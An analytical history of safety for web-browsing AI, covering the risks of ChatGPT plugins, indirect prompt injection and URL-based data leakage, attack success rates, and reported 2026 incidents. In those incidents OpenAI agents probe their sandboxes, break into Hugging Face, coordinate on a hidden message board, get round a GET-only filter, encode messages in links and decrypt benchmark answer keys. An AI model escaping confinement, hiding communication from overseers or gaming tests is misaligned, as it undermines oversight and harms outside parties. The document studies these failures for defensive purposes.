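OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to use its new tools, so the silence about training was a real omission. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, first assumed that plugins worked through written instructions alone. He corrected himself in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* after Wolfram, one of the plugin developers, explained that OpenAI had taught the model when to call Wolfram's service. OpenAI did not say whether the browsing model had practised on live or stored pages, which readers of the WebGPT paper would have wanted to know.

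Red teamers try to make the system misbehave, whereas a tripwire test shows what the model does without encouragement. Only a tripwire test is likely to reveal something like the forged Wikipedia source, because nobody asks for the forgery and a red team looking for ways to send spam, for example, could miss it.

In a gradual release, the developer first connects the model to the internet for a few people and then finds out what goes wrong, which reverses the order that Nakano and colleagues had proposed. A company can also demand proof of safety beforehand, but OpenAI commits only to the gradual release in its announcement.

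The Future of Life Institute's *FLI open letter*, dated 22 March, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It held that confidence in a system's safety must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", which is close to the WebGPT team's earlier wording, though the letter concerned training in general. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, asked how anyone would ever know that it was safe to resume, and why the same caution would not apply forever. The WebGPT paper had not answered that question either.

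### Arguments over the launch

Mowshowitz reviewed each safeguard and found most of them weak. He wondered how long the browser would stay limited to GET requests, and pointed out that users who wanted to do more could enable a different plugin, such as Zapier, which could reach their private accounts. He also reported that people had uncovered more than 80 unreleased plugins by removing one parameter from a request, and that only checks on the user's own computer prevented people from using them. He thought the red teams had found many problems but had been looking for the wrong kind.

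He then gave a counterargument. Developers could already call GPT-4 from their own programs and connect it to whatever they liked, so a model that was dangerous with plugins was already dangerous without them. But plugins would lead more people to make such connections, because they made it easy for people who could not code, gave developers a reason to build more of them, and encouraged careless habits. OpenAI's training also made the model better at using plugins than a home-made version would be. This seems a fair account, since the launch added little to what skilled programmers could do with GPT-4 but a lot to what other people could do.

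Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher on the red team that tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, asked publicly whether people could pause before they "scramble to deeply integrate LLMs everywhere in the economy". Willison (2023) quoted the remark in April. Leike was concerned that nobody understood how the technology worked and that many systems built on the same model could fail together.

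A short forum post, also called *ChatGPT plugins*, made a more alarmed argument. Its author accepted that GPT-4 might not be capable of destroying civilisation but expected businesses to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive. The connections would then already be in place when a dangerous model arrived. WIRED's *ChatGPT Unleashed* (2023) reported a milder worry, that companies might rely too much on OpenAI. The forum post's prediction was too gloomy, at least in the short term, since OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browser for twelve weeks that summer without serious economic disruption.

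OpenAI defended gradual release as a way to study "real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". People who were not defending the company also supported this argument. Heather Frase, another member of the red team, stressed that systems "behave differently once they're actually in use", according to CSET's *OpenAI's red team*. She wanted a public ledger of incidents so that others could learn from them. HeraldNet's *Elon Musk wants chatbots to pause; it's too late*, a commentary critical of the launch, likewise argued that testers could cover only a fraction of what millions of users would try, so nobody would know the full risks until after release. It called plugins a gamble for this reason, while OpenAI used the same point to justify starting small.

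How much a small start helps depends on how common the problem is. As an invented example, suppose that one conversation in 100,000 causes some particular harm, and that 1,000 early users have ten conversations each. The chance that the harm appears at all is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. If OpenAI then opens the feature to a million people who use it equally often, the harm occurs about 100 times. A trial of this size would be very likely to reveal a problem that affects one conversation in a hundred, but it would usually miss the rare one. It also depends on someone reporting the problem, and a stranger whose website suffers may not know that ChatGPT was responsible.

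Readers of Mowshowitz's post argued over whether people would learn anything from early failures. One preferred that the models break "now while stakes are low", so that the public would learn how hard they are to steer. Others replied that OpenAI already knew as much as the public was likely to learn and had gone ahead anyway. They feared that a run of minor privacy breaches and scams would get people used to such incidents and make them less worried about worse ones. Hilton and Habryka had had the same disagreement about a research model, but this one was about a product that millions of people might use.

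Another reader blamed the safety community, arguing that its members had explained for years that boxing could not hold a superintelligence, and that companies had concluded there was no point in trying. The reader found it strange to complain about plugins when nobody had insisted on keeping models offline. That is slightly unfair to Habryka, who had objected to WebGPT on roughly those grounds in 2022. But most of the older arguments did concern machines far more capable than GPT-4, and they were little help in deciding what a moderately capable model should be able to access.

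### AutoGPT

Developers soon showed that they did not need plugins. On 30 March, a week after the announcement, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the model wrote its own plan and commands, such as searching the web or saving a file. The design resembled the loop that ARC had built to test whether GPT-4 was dangerous, but anyone with access to OpenAI's models could run AutoGPT at home.

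AutoGPT used its own browsing software, so none of the safeguards on ChatGPT's browser applied to it. By default it asked the user to approve each command, but a "continuous" setting removed that step. Gwern had predicted years earlier that developers would want to remove such approval steps.

Developers were enthusiastic, but people who worried about AI risk thought that plugins and planning loops together would turn a system that answered questions into an agent. Some alignment researchers were more hopeful, because such an agent writes its plans in ordinary English, which a person can read and check. AutoGPT often repeated itself or lost track of its goal, so it did little harm. Its example gives some support for learning from weak systems, but also shows that a company's restrictions have little effect when it sells access to the same model without them.

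### A study of 268 plugins

OpenAI's plugin store grew from 12 outside services at launch to 799 by 1 August. In September, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) reported on its plugins in *LLM Platform Security*. They first listed ways in which plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. They then collected the descriptions and request lists of the 268 plugins available on 6 June and read them by hand. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed and tested it, revising their list of attacks as they learned more. They did not attack anyone or publish any plugins of their own.

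Some plugins requested or received sensitive information. ChatSSHPlug, which let people manage a server through ChatGPT, requested the server's password or private key. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, sent its developer a conversation containing login details during the test. The description of a plugin called Magic said that ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information, but ChatGPT still passed on a name, date of birth and health problems that the researchers had mentioned earlier in the conversation.

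Other plugins changed how ChatGPT behaved. AMZPRO, which helped people write product listings for Amazon, included an instruction to reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. The Expedia plugin's description included an instruction to use Expedia for any travel question. When two rival travel plugins were also enabled, ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking the user which one to use.

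Iqbal and colleagues found no proof of malice and noted that bugs or poor design could explain what they saw. They reported examples rather than rates, so the share of plugins that were risky can't be estimated from their study. But the weakness seen in AMZPRO was not limited to that plugin. WebGPT's safety case relied on a list of ten commands that its own developers had written. In the plugin store, outside developers wrote the list in ordinary language, so each entry could also serve as an instruction to the model.

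The distinction between GET and POST was not much help either. Kayak's plugin searched for flights with a POST request, so a GET-only rule would have blocked it for no benefit, since a search changes nothing. OpenAI instead required plugins to ask for confirmation before requests that might alter a user's data. This test is more sensible, but it depends on each developer to apply it honestly.

OpenAI had other rules too, including one against changing a plugin after approval. Iqbal and colleagues thought the rules insufficient and not fully enforced, and they cited information that a single person reviewed every plugin in the store. All the plugins a user enabled shared one conversation, so a thorough reviewer would have had to consider combinations as well. With 268 plugins there are

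268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778

possible pairs. Most would be harmless, but nobody could have checked them all. The study recommended keeping plugins apart from one another, as web browsers do with websites, and giving each one only the permissions it needs.

The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were at risk as well as the platform. At least one plugin developer told them that it had reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

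### Browse with Bing goes away and comes back

In the summer of 2023, users discovered that ChatGPT's browser could sometimes give them the full text of paywalled newspaper articles if they supplied the address and asked for it. People shared their successes on Reddit, according to Tech.co (2023). OpenAI then withdrew the feature, writing that it wanted to "do right by content owners".

Accounts of the timing differ slightly, but OpenAI's own notes give this sequence:

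| Date in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Browsing opens to a small group from a waitlist |
| 12 May | Beta version starts to reach all ChatGPT Plus subscribers |
| 22 June | Browsing arrives in the mobile app |
| 3 July | OpenAI disables browsing |
| 27 September | Browsing starts to return for Plus subscribers |
| 17 October | Browsing leaves beta |

Lazzaro dated the first release to June, which fits only the mobile version. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023) dates OpenAI's public message about the withdrawal to 4 July, a day after the browsing feature went offline. The beta had lasted just over seven weeks.

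OpenAI did not explain how the paywalls failed. One likely reason is that many sites send the whole article and then hide it with a script, which a browser that keeps only the text never runs. Google's Web Accelerator got past "Are you sure?" boxes in much the same way in 2005.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023), Microsoft's head of Bing said that Bing Chat already had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked the page, and offered to tell OpenAI to check its own product. ChatGPT's browsing feature also used Bing but lacked this safeguard.

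None of the early safety arguments had covered this harm. Nakano and colleagues worried about a model that changed the web, and critics of GET requests worried about links that deleted things. Here the request changed nothing on the publisher's server, and the loss came when the text reached someone who had not paid for it. The ReAct team came closer, because they worried that looking up private or inappropriate information could itself be harmful, but their concern was privacy. The nearest warning came at the launch, when VentureBeat asked in *5 ways OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins could change the AI game* what would happen to websites if ChatGPT could take their content for free. OpenAI had thought about publishers as well, but a publisher can use robots.txt only to state whether a visitor may open a page, not to forbid repeating what is on it.

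Hilton's more general argument, that early use reveals problems while they are still small, held up better. "This is why we started with a beta", OpenAI wrote after the withdrawal. The problem was small and the company corrected it, but testers had read articles for free at the publishers' expense.

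## Hostile pages and leaked data under read-only browsing, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's browser harmed websites when it got past their paywalls, but websites can also harm the people who use a browsing model. The risk section of the WebGPT paper, by Nakano and colleagues, considers what a model might do to the web but leaves out this danger. It does not discuss indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a page can hijack the model even when its browsing is read-only.

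WebGPT was a poor target for attackers because it saw little of the user beyond one question and could send text only to Bing. A hostile page could probably have done no worse than steer it towards a bad source. The chatbots of 2023 were more exposed because their developers had trained them to follow all kinds of instructions in ordinary language, and users told them about their work and health. OpenAI's red teamers found injection attacks through plugins before the plugins launched that March.

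### Instructions hidden in a page

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot, and chat applications they built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. Their applications had mock tools for searching, fetching web addresses, handling email and storing notes, which returned prepared text and contacted no real websites. To test Bing Chat, they hid instructions in pages on their own computers and used a feature of the Edge browser that lets the chatbot read whatever page the user has open.

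In one session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked Bing Chat about the weather. Hidden text instructed the model to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot asked about plans for the next day, then about work, then whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a "secret online community" whose address contained the name in scrambled form. The hidden text had given only the goal, and the model worked out the questions itself, so a more capable model might also be more useful to whoever hijacks it.

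Other hidden instructions made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or refuse to use *The New York Times* as a source. When the researchers asked for evidence against the newspaper, the chatbot searched for articles that would support its claim. These attacks worked without the chatbot filling in a form, logging in or buying anything. The mock applications, which had more access, did more damage. An email assistant passed the hidden instructions on to the user's contacts, and an application with a memory saved them and followed them again in a later session. The attack on Copilot was much less effective when the planted text was part of a larger program.

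Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded. They also planted nothing on the public web, so they did not test whether a search engine would deliver a hostile page to a victim. But many of their attacks worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Bing Chat also blocked some forbidden requests when a user typed them but followed the same text when it came from a page.

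The attack works because instructions, question and page reach the model as one sequence of text, from which it calculates

p(next fragment | instructions, question, page)

Developers can label the part of the input that comes from the page and train the model to give it less authority. But the label is also part of the input, and respecting it is a learned behavior that an unusual page may be able to override. Greshake and colleagues compared reading an untrusted page to running an untrusted program.

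### How a request to read sends information

Even a GET request can leak private data, because the address can contain it. Suppose a gardener in Leeds asks a chatbot when to plant beans, and the model opens an address on a gardening site that ends in "planting?crop=beans&town=Leeds". The site needs the town to give the right dates, and it now has a record that someone asked about Leeds. The gardener would probably not mind, but if hidden instructions had caused the model to put something private in the address, the site would have a record of that too.

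The HTTP standard's definition of a "safe" request protects the server's owner but does not limit what the owner can learn from the request. A rule that allows only GET requests, like the one OpenAI set for ChatGPT's browser in 2023, therefore does not stop requests from leaking data to that owner. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that such a request can happen in the background, for example when the software loads an image, so the user may never notice.

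The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a form of URL-based data exfiltration to OpenAI in early 2023 that required no click from the user. According to his account on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI at first showed little interest in fixing it, while Microsoft dealt with the same flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally blocking images. OpenAI added a check on URLs in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways around it and discovered that the company's iPhone and Mac apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

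### OpenAI's public-link rule

Under the current rule, ChatGPT can open an address on its own only if that exact address is already public on the web. To check, software looks for the address in the records of OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores public pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is there, the page loads. If it isn't, the software either tells the model to try another site or shows the user a warning and asks for permission.

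The reasoning is that an address that existed before the conversation and independently of it is unlikely to contain anything from it. In the gardening example, the address of a general page about beans would pass, but an address that also contained the name of the gardener's street would almost certainly fail.

OpenAI had considered a simpler rule that allows only well-known websites, but rejected it for two stated reasons. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route a request through one of them. A short list of sites would also produce so many warnings that people would start approving them without reading them. The public-link rule can also lead to excessive warnings. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, even if the link is harmless.

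WebGPT had a similar limit, since it could follow only links that already existed on the web. Nakano and colleagues wanted to keep the model from affecting the outside world, whereas OpenAI's 2026 rule protects users by stopping outsiders from learning about them.

| | WebGPT's limit, 2021 | Public-link rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may open | Any search result or link on a page it has opened | Any address that the crawler has recorded |
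| Can the model write an address? | No | Yes, but new ones need the user's approval |
| Private data written into an address | Blocked, because the model cannot write one | Blocked or shown to the user first |
| A public link that deletes something | Allowed | Allowed if the crawler has recorded it |
| A personal link, such as one in an email | Out of reach, because the model had no email | Probably needs approval |
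| Hidden instructions | Not addressed | Not addressed |

WebGPT's limit was stricter about web addresses, but it suited a system that only researched questions. OpenAI needed another rule once its products could write web addresses, load images and read a user's email.

Neither rule completely stops leaks, because the choice of page also carries information. If a model can open any one of N public pages, its choice can reveal up to

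log₂ N bits

A choice among 1,024 pages carries ten bits, enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the user. Sending a long document this way would take many requests. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement that complicates attacks, and suggests stopping the model from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. In the same post, he raises the concern that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may build new features without it.

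### Other safeguards in current products

Using stored pages, as OpenAI's "cached" search mode does, gives better protection against leaking data through web addresses, because an attacker's server receives no request. Stored pages can still contain hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues made this point about models that consult only a private collection of documents.

Companies also limit what a model can do inside a user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) discusses the agent in the company's web browser, Atlas. The agent can click and type as its user would. OpenAI recommends running it logged out unless the task requires an account, or letting it log in only to particular sites. The company also advises against vague requests, such as asking the agent to deal with all of one's email, because a broad task makes it easier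 for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

The Atlas agent should ask the user before making purchases, sending emails and taking some other steps. OpenAI described an attack that shows why. A user with a hostile email in their inbox asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI discovered this attack with another model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. The attacking model could try an idea in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning and improve the attack before submitting it. OpenAI then trained the Atlas agent to resist the attacks this model had found.

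OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the effect of asking for confirmation, although in tests of mistakes rather than hidden instructions. The tests simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and in 7.4% once OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, because it was already more careful. Its rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

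The policy reaches the model as instructions, so it works only if the model follows them, and a hijacker tries to make the model follow other instructions instead. The public-link rule is less vulnerable because separate software enforces it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for more protection of this second kind. An attacker needs both a way to influence the model and a harmful action for it to take, such as sending data to a stranger. If developers control the action, manipulating the model achieves little. Read-only browsing follows the same principle, but early versions failed to block one harmful action, opening a web address written to leak data.

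Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two checks that together form the main protection in the company's "auto mode". "Probes" inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. A classifier, which sorts actions into safe and dangerous, can block what the model tries to do next.

### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates range from zero to above 95%, mostly because the tests differ. Results depend on whether the attacker can revise a failed attempt, how many attempts are allowed and whether the product's safeguards are on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly cautions that such figures measure attempts in a test, not the chance that a real product will be breached.

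Three papers from 2026 add to the companies' own figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the model did something harmful and hid it from the user. *INFUSE* tested many models without added defences. *BrowseSafe++* compared fixed attacks with ones an attacker could revise after seeing how the model responded.

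| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser use | Claude Fable 5.1; 110 test environments, 10 attempts in each; attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% without safeguards, 0% in auto mode |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Fable 5.1; 40 scenarios, 200 attempts in each; attacker trained on the same scenarios | 56.87% without probes, 12.80% with them |
| OpenAI, internal test | GPT-6 Astra; attacks written by another model | 0.21% |
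| OpenAI, outside test | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards; 1,810 selected attacks, success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models; over 271,000 attempts by people who could see the whole conversation | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models, no added defences | 19.6% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, fixed attacks | Seven agents, 1,024 tasks | 0.49% to 4.00% |
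| *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks | The same agents and tasks, up to 64 attempts | 30.66% to 95.41% |

The last two rows are the most informative. The fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% of GPT-5.5's tasks, the lowest rate of any agent, but revised attacks succeeded on 65.23%. A low score against a fixed list may mean only that the developers have defended against the attacks on it. A real attacker would usually have fewer chances to practise than the one in this test, but could write a single page that thousands of agents read.

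Anthropic's results also show that a filter against hacking misuse increased the risk from injection attacks. When the filter is triggered, the request goes from Fable 5.1 to an older model, which is sometimes easier to hijack. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 came after such a handover. In the coding test, all the successful attacks did, and no injection succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

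More capable models do not reliably resist attacks better. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The contest's organisers found that a model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did. This complicates the WebGPT team's view that risk grows with capability, since a strong model can be harder to hijack than a weak one, though it can also do more for an attacker who succeeds.

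### Can the risk become tolerable?

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without safeguards, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. By September, an attacker with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios succeeded in two against Fable 5.1. The tests may not be identical, but that is a large change in seven months. The Decoder suggested that an intermediate model, Claude Opus 5, might have solved the problem for browsers, because no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios.

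That went further than the evidence allowed. If n independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 / n

which for 129 scenarios is 2.3%, and even this covers only attacks of the kinds tested. When Anthropic later tried Opus 5 on the 110 browser environments, attacks succeeded in seven of them without safeguards, though in none with auto mode on.

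On the pessimistic view, training cannot remove the weakness as long as a model reads instructions and data as one stream. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that filters may fail too, because a simple filter may miss disguised instructions and one capable of understanding them may itself be hijacked. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from real attacks, which increasingly resemble scams aimed at people. In a 2025 attack, a plausible message about staff records led ChatGPT to pass on personal details in half of the tests. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect deception, often without the relevant context. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

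The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The expected harm is roughly

N × p × h

where N is the number of times an agent meets a hostile page, p is the chance that it obeys and h is the damage it can then do. The pessimists are probably right that p will not reach zero, and N grows as more people use agents. If agents meet hostile pages a million times and obey 0.1% of the time, attackers succeed 1,000 times. Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on h. A thousand slanted answers about holiday hotels would be a nuisance, but a thousand emptied bank accounts would not be acceptable to anyone.

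OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it caps the refunds. The comparison is helpful, but copies of a model all have the same weaknesses, unlike human workers. Different models also share some weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks. Developers who rely on several layers of AI to check one another should therefore not assume that the layers will fail independently.

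Limiting what a hijacked agent can do protects least against attacks that manipulate its answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks got Claude Sonnet 5 to change something in an application 7.90% of the time and to give the answer the attacker wanted 40.57% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 28.52% and 81.43%. Read-only browsing prevents most attacks of the first kind but not the second, which succeeded more often against both models. Only the person reading the answer is left to catch the manipulation, and they may have little reason to doubt a confident reply with links to its sources.

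## From live web training to offline copies of the web, 2025 to 2026

WebGPT was a poor test of the prediction that training would reward a model for exploiting the web. Its browser couldn't fill in forms, the version OpenAI evaluated wasn't trained with RL, and GPT-3 was too weak to find many exploits. By 2025 companies were using RL to train much stronger models to browse. In 2026 some of OpenAI's models misbehaved on the internet, and the company published enough about the causes to allow a rough test of the prediction.

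### Browsing agents trained by RL

In February 2025, OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT. It spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question, reading many web pages and writing a report with citations. OpenAI said it had trained the model on real-world tasks that required a browser and programming tools, using the RL methods behind its earlier model o1. Habryka's phrase "reinforcement learning on the internet" was a poor description of WebGPT, but it fits deep research much better. OpenAI's description did not make clear whether the browser opened live pages or stored copies during training.

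Later statements partly answer that question for OpenAI's most capable models, which it calls frontier models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company switched off internet access for some training and testing tasks, which implies that other tasks had it. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed live access from all frontier training in October 2026. Until then, OpenAI had apparently let models far more capable than GPT-3 browse the live web during training.

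The scoring can also differ from WebGPT's. If a question has a short factual answer, software can compare the model's answer with an answer key instead of asking people which answer they prefer. A forged source then earns nothing, but finding the key earns full marks. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly with probability s, or find a leaked answer with probability l. Looking for the leak scores better on average when

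l > s

On easy tasks, s is high, so honest attempts usually succeed. On a task the model almost never solves, s is close to zero, so even a small chance of finding the answer online is better than another honest attempt.

### Answers on the open web

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that when several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together on the BrowseComp test, 11 of their answers came from leaked or published test material. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In nine cases the model came across an answer that someone had posted online. In the other two, it guessed that the question came from a test, worked out which test, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

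That is 0.87% of the questions, compared with 0.24% for a single copy working alone. Anthropic did not consider this misaligned behaviour, because nobody had told the model to avoid such material. That seems fair, but an RL run that scored only the final answer would have rewarded decrypted answers as highly as honest ones. WebGPT's filter against copied answers might have caught some of the posted answers, but it could not have recognised an encrypted one.

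Anthropic also noticed that some online shops create a page for every search, even when no product matches. The agents' searches had left lasting pages on the web that later agents working on the same questions could find. This is a mild version of the old objection to GET requests, since the agents had only searched and the shops' software created the pages. One page is harmless, but a large training run could leave many, and some would reveal how earlier agents had approached a question.

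### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the limits on their network access and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its initial account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for solutions to the test they were taking and obtained some from Hugging Face's database.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must attack software and retrieve hidden text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its released products from helping with dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary browsing assistant would act similarly, but much better evidence of what motivated these models.

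In its August report, OpenAI identified looking up solutions online as a primary driver. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

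This fits the idea that agents look for leaked answers when honest work has almost no chance of success. Time may also explain some of it, because agents rarely gave up and those that reasoned for an extremely long time were responsible for most of the incident. An agent stuck on an impossible task therefore also had longer to find the message board.

An independent investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through the board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the others refused. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and describes others that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

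### What the training had reinforced

The 2021 prediction was about training, but the July attack happened during testing. To find the source of the behaviour, OpenAI used automated monitors to review records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Agents in that run increasingly searched for hidden files or the code that graded their work, inspected network settings, and probed the limits of their tools. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced this out-of-bounds probing, which "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

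This largely supports Nakano and colleagues' account of how a harmful habit develops. The model found a shortcut that sometimes earned a reward, and training made it more common. But most of the probing targeted the training environment rather than other people's websites. OpenAI also did not report training a second copy without rewarding the probing, so it is unknown how much of the July behaviour those rewards caused.

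The warning about risks during training has stronger support. An agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and on 26 May another gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. A safety test just before release would have come too late to prevent either. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant that activity was.

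The message board also shows how RL can encourage cooperation that nobody set out to reward. According to OpenAI, an agent would often leave a note in an outside system as a memory aid, and others noticed it and realised they could communicate there. Because leaving and reading notes could each improve the score of the agent doing it, training could strengthen both habits without ever crediting an agent for helping another. This mechanism is an inference. OpenAI's own explanation is that the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which it had allowed agents to work together. Either way, severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common as the training run went on.

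Christiano's point that training reinforces only what improves the score still holds. But in July many agents continued to attack Hugging Face when doing so could no longer improve their scores. Most had already obtained the correct hidden text by cheating. They had read the test's public documentation and believed the marking software would also check how they found the text. OpenAI's version made no such check. The rewards a model received in training don't reliably predict what it will do when it misunderstands how it is being scored.

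### A public wiki and a million links

The incident closest to the forged Wikipedia article took place on a smaller site, a German wiki. Researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents used 3,700 names, shared test answers, and discussed ways around their restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup whose title began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment.

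The agents had changed a public reference site to do better on a test, much as Nakano and colleagues had feared. However, the agents used the wiki as a shared notebook, not to impress the person judging an answer. Neither Ars Technica nor eSecurity Planet mentions a false article written to support a citation. The burden on the site's owner was similar, since somebody had to clean up thousands of unwanted messages.

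OpenAI had apparently tried to prevent such posts with a rule much like the one it gave ChatGPT's browser in 2023. Willison inferred from an investigation of the agents' activity that a filter on their web traffic allowed only GET requests, except to a short list of approved sites. At least one agent found a way to send POST requests to a site not on the list. The WebGPT team had relied on its models being too weak to get past such a rule, but by 2026 OpenAI could no longer do so.

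Web addresses can also hold information. In August OpenAI described agents that wrote messages into web addresses listed on a page other agents could read. The headline of a September Fortune report, linked from Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, put the number of links containing encoded information at nearly 1 million. These agents stored the information deliberately, whereas the online shops in Anthropic's account had kept agents' searches by accident. A rule against filling in forms does not stop this if a service keeps a public record of the addresses it receives.

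### Evidence for the defenders of access

Hilton and Christiano can also claim support from these events. The models in OpenAI's July test had no direct internet access. They were supposed to reach only an internal service for installing software packages, but they broke out through it. Hilton had argued that more capable models need less access to do serious harm, and here a package installer was enough. Christiano had warned that a laboratory relying on boxing would be in serious trouble after a single leak. Hugging Face survived this leak, but hundreds of agents were able to take advantage of it.

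OpenAI also tested how much its product safeguards help. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, similar to the tripwire tests that the WebGPT paper had proposed but not designed. OpenAI found that the software and instructions surrounding the model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that a connected product can be much safer than an isolated test without such safeguards, and that internet access alone is a poor measure of danger.

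A hundredfold reduction may still be too little when there are many agents. As an invented example, suppose that one run in ten compromises the infrastructure without the safeguards and one in a thousand does with them. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one compromise is still

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%, and on a shared message board one success can help every other agent.

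Another point in favour of access is that monitoring could have caught the breach early. OpenAI has monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it had not applied them to the July tests. It calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors knowing what to look for.

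Hilton and Christiano had also hoped that early failures would teach developers to build safer systems, and to some extent they did. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which directly addresses the 198 unsolved tasks. But the lesson came from an attack on another company rather than from the nearly harmless reward hacking that Christiano had in mind. The warning signs of late May had not been enough to teach it.

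### Two pauses

OpenAI responded by slowing its own research.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused RL on its latest models for two weeks |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches an outside chatbot, and a second pause follows |
| 28 September | OpenAI proposes written safety documentation for frontier training runs |
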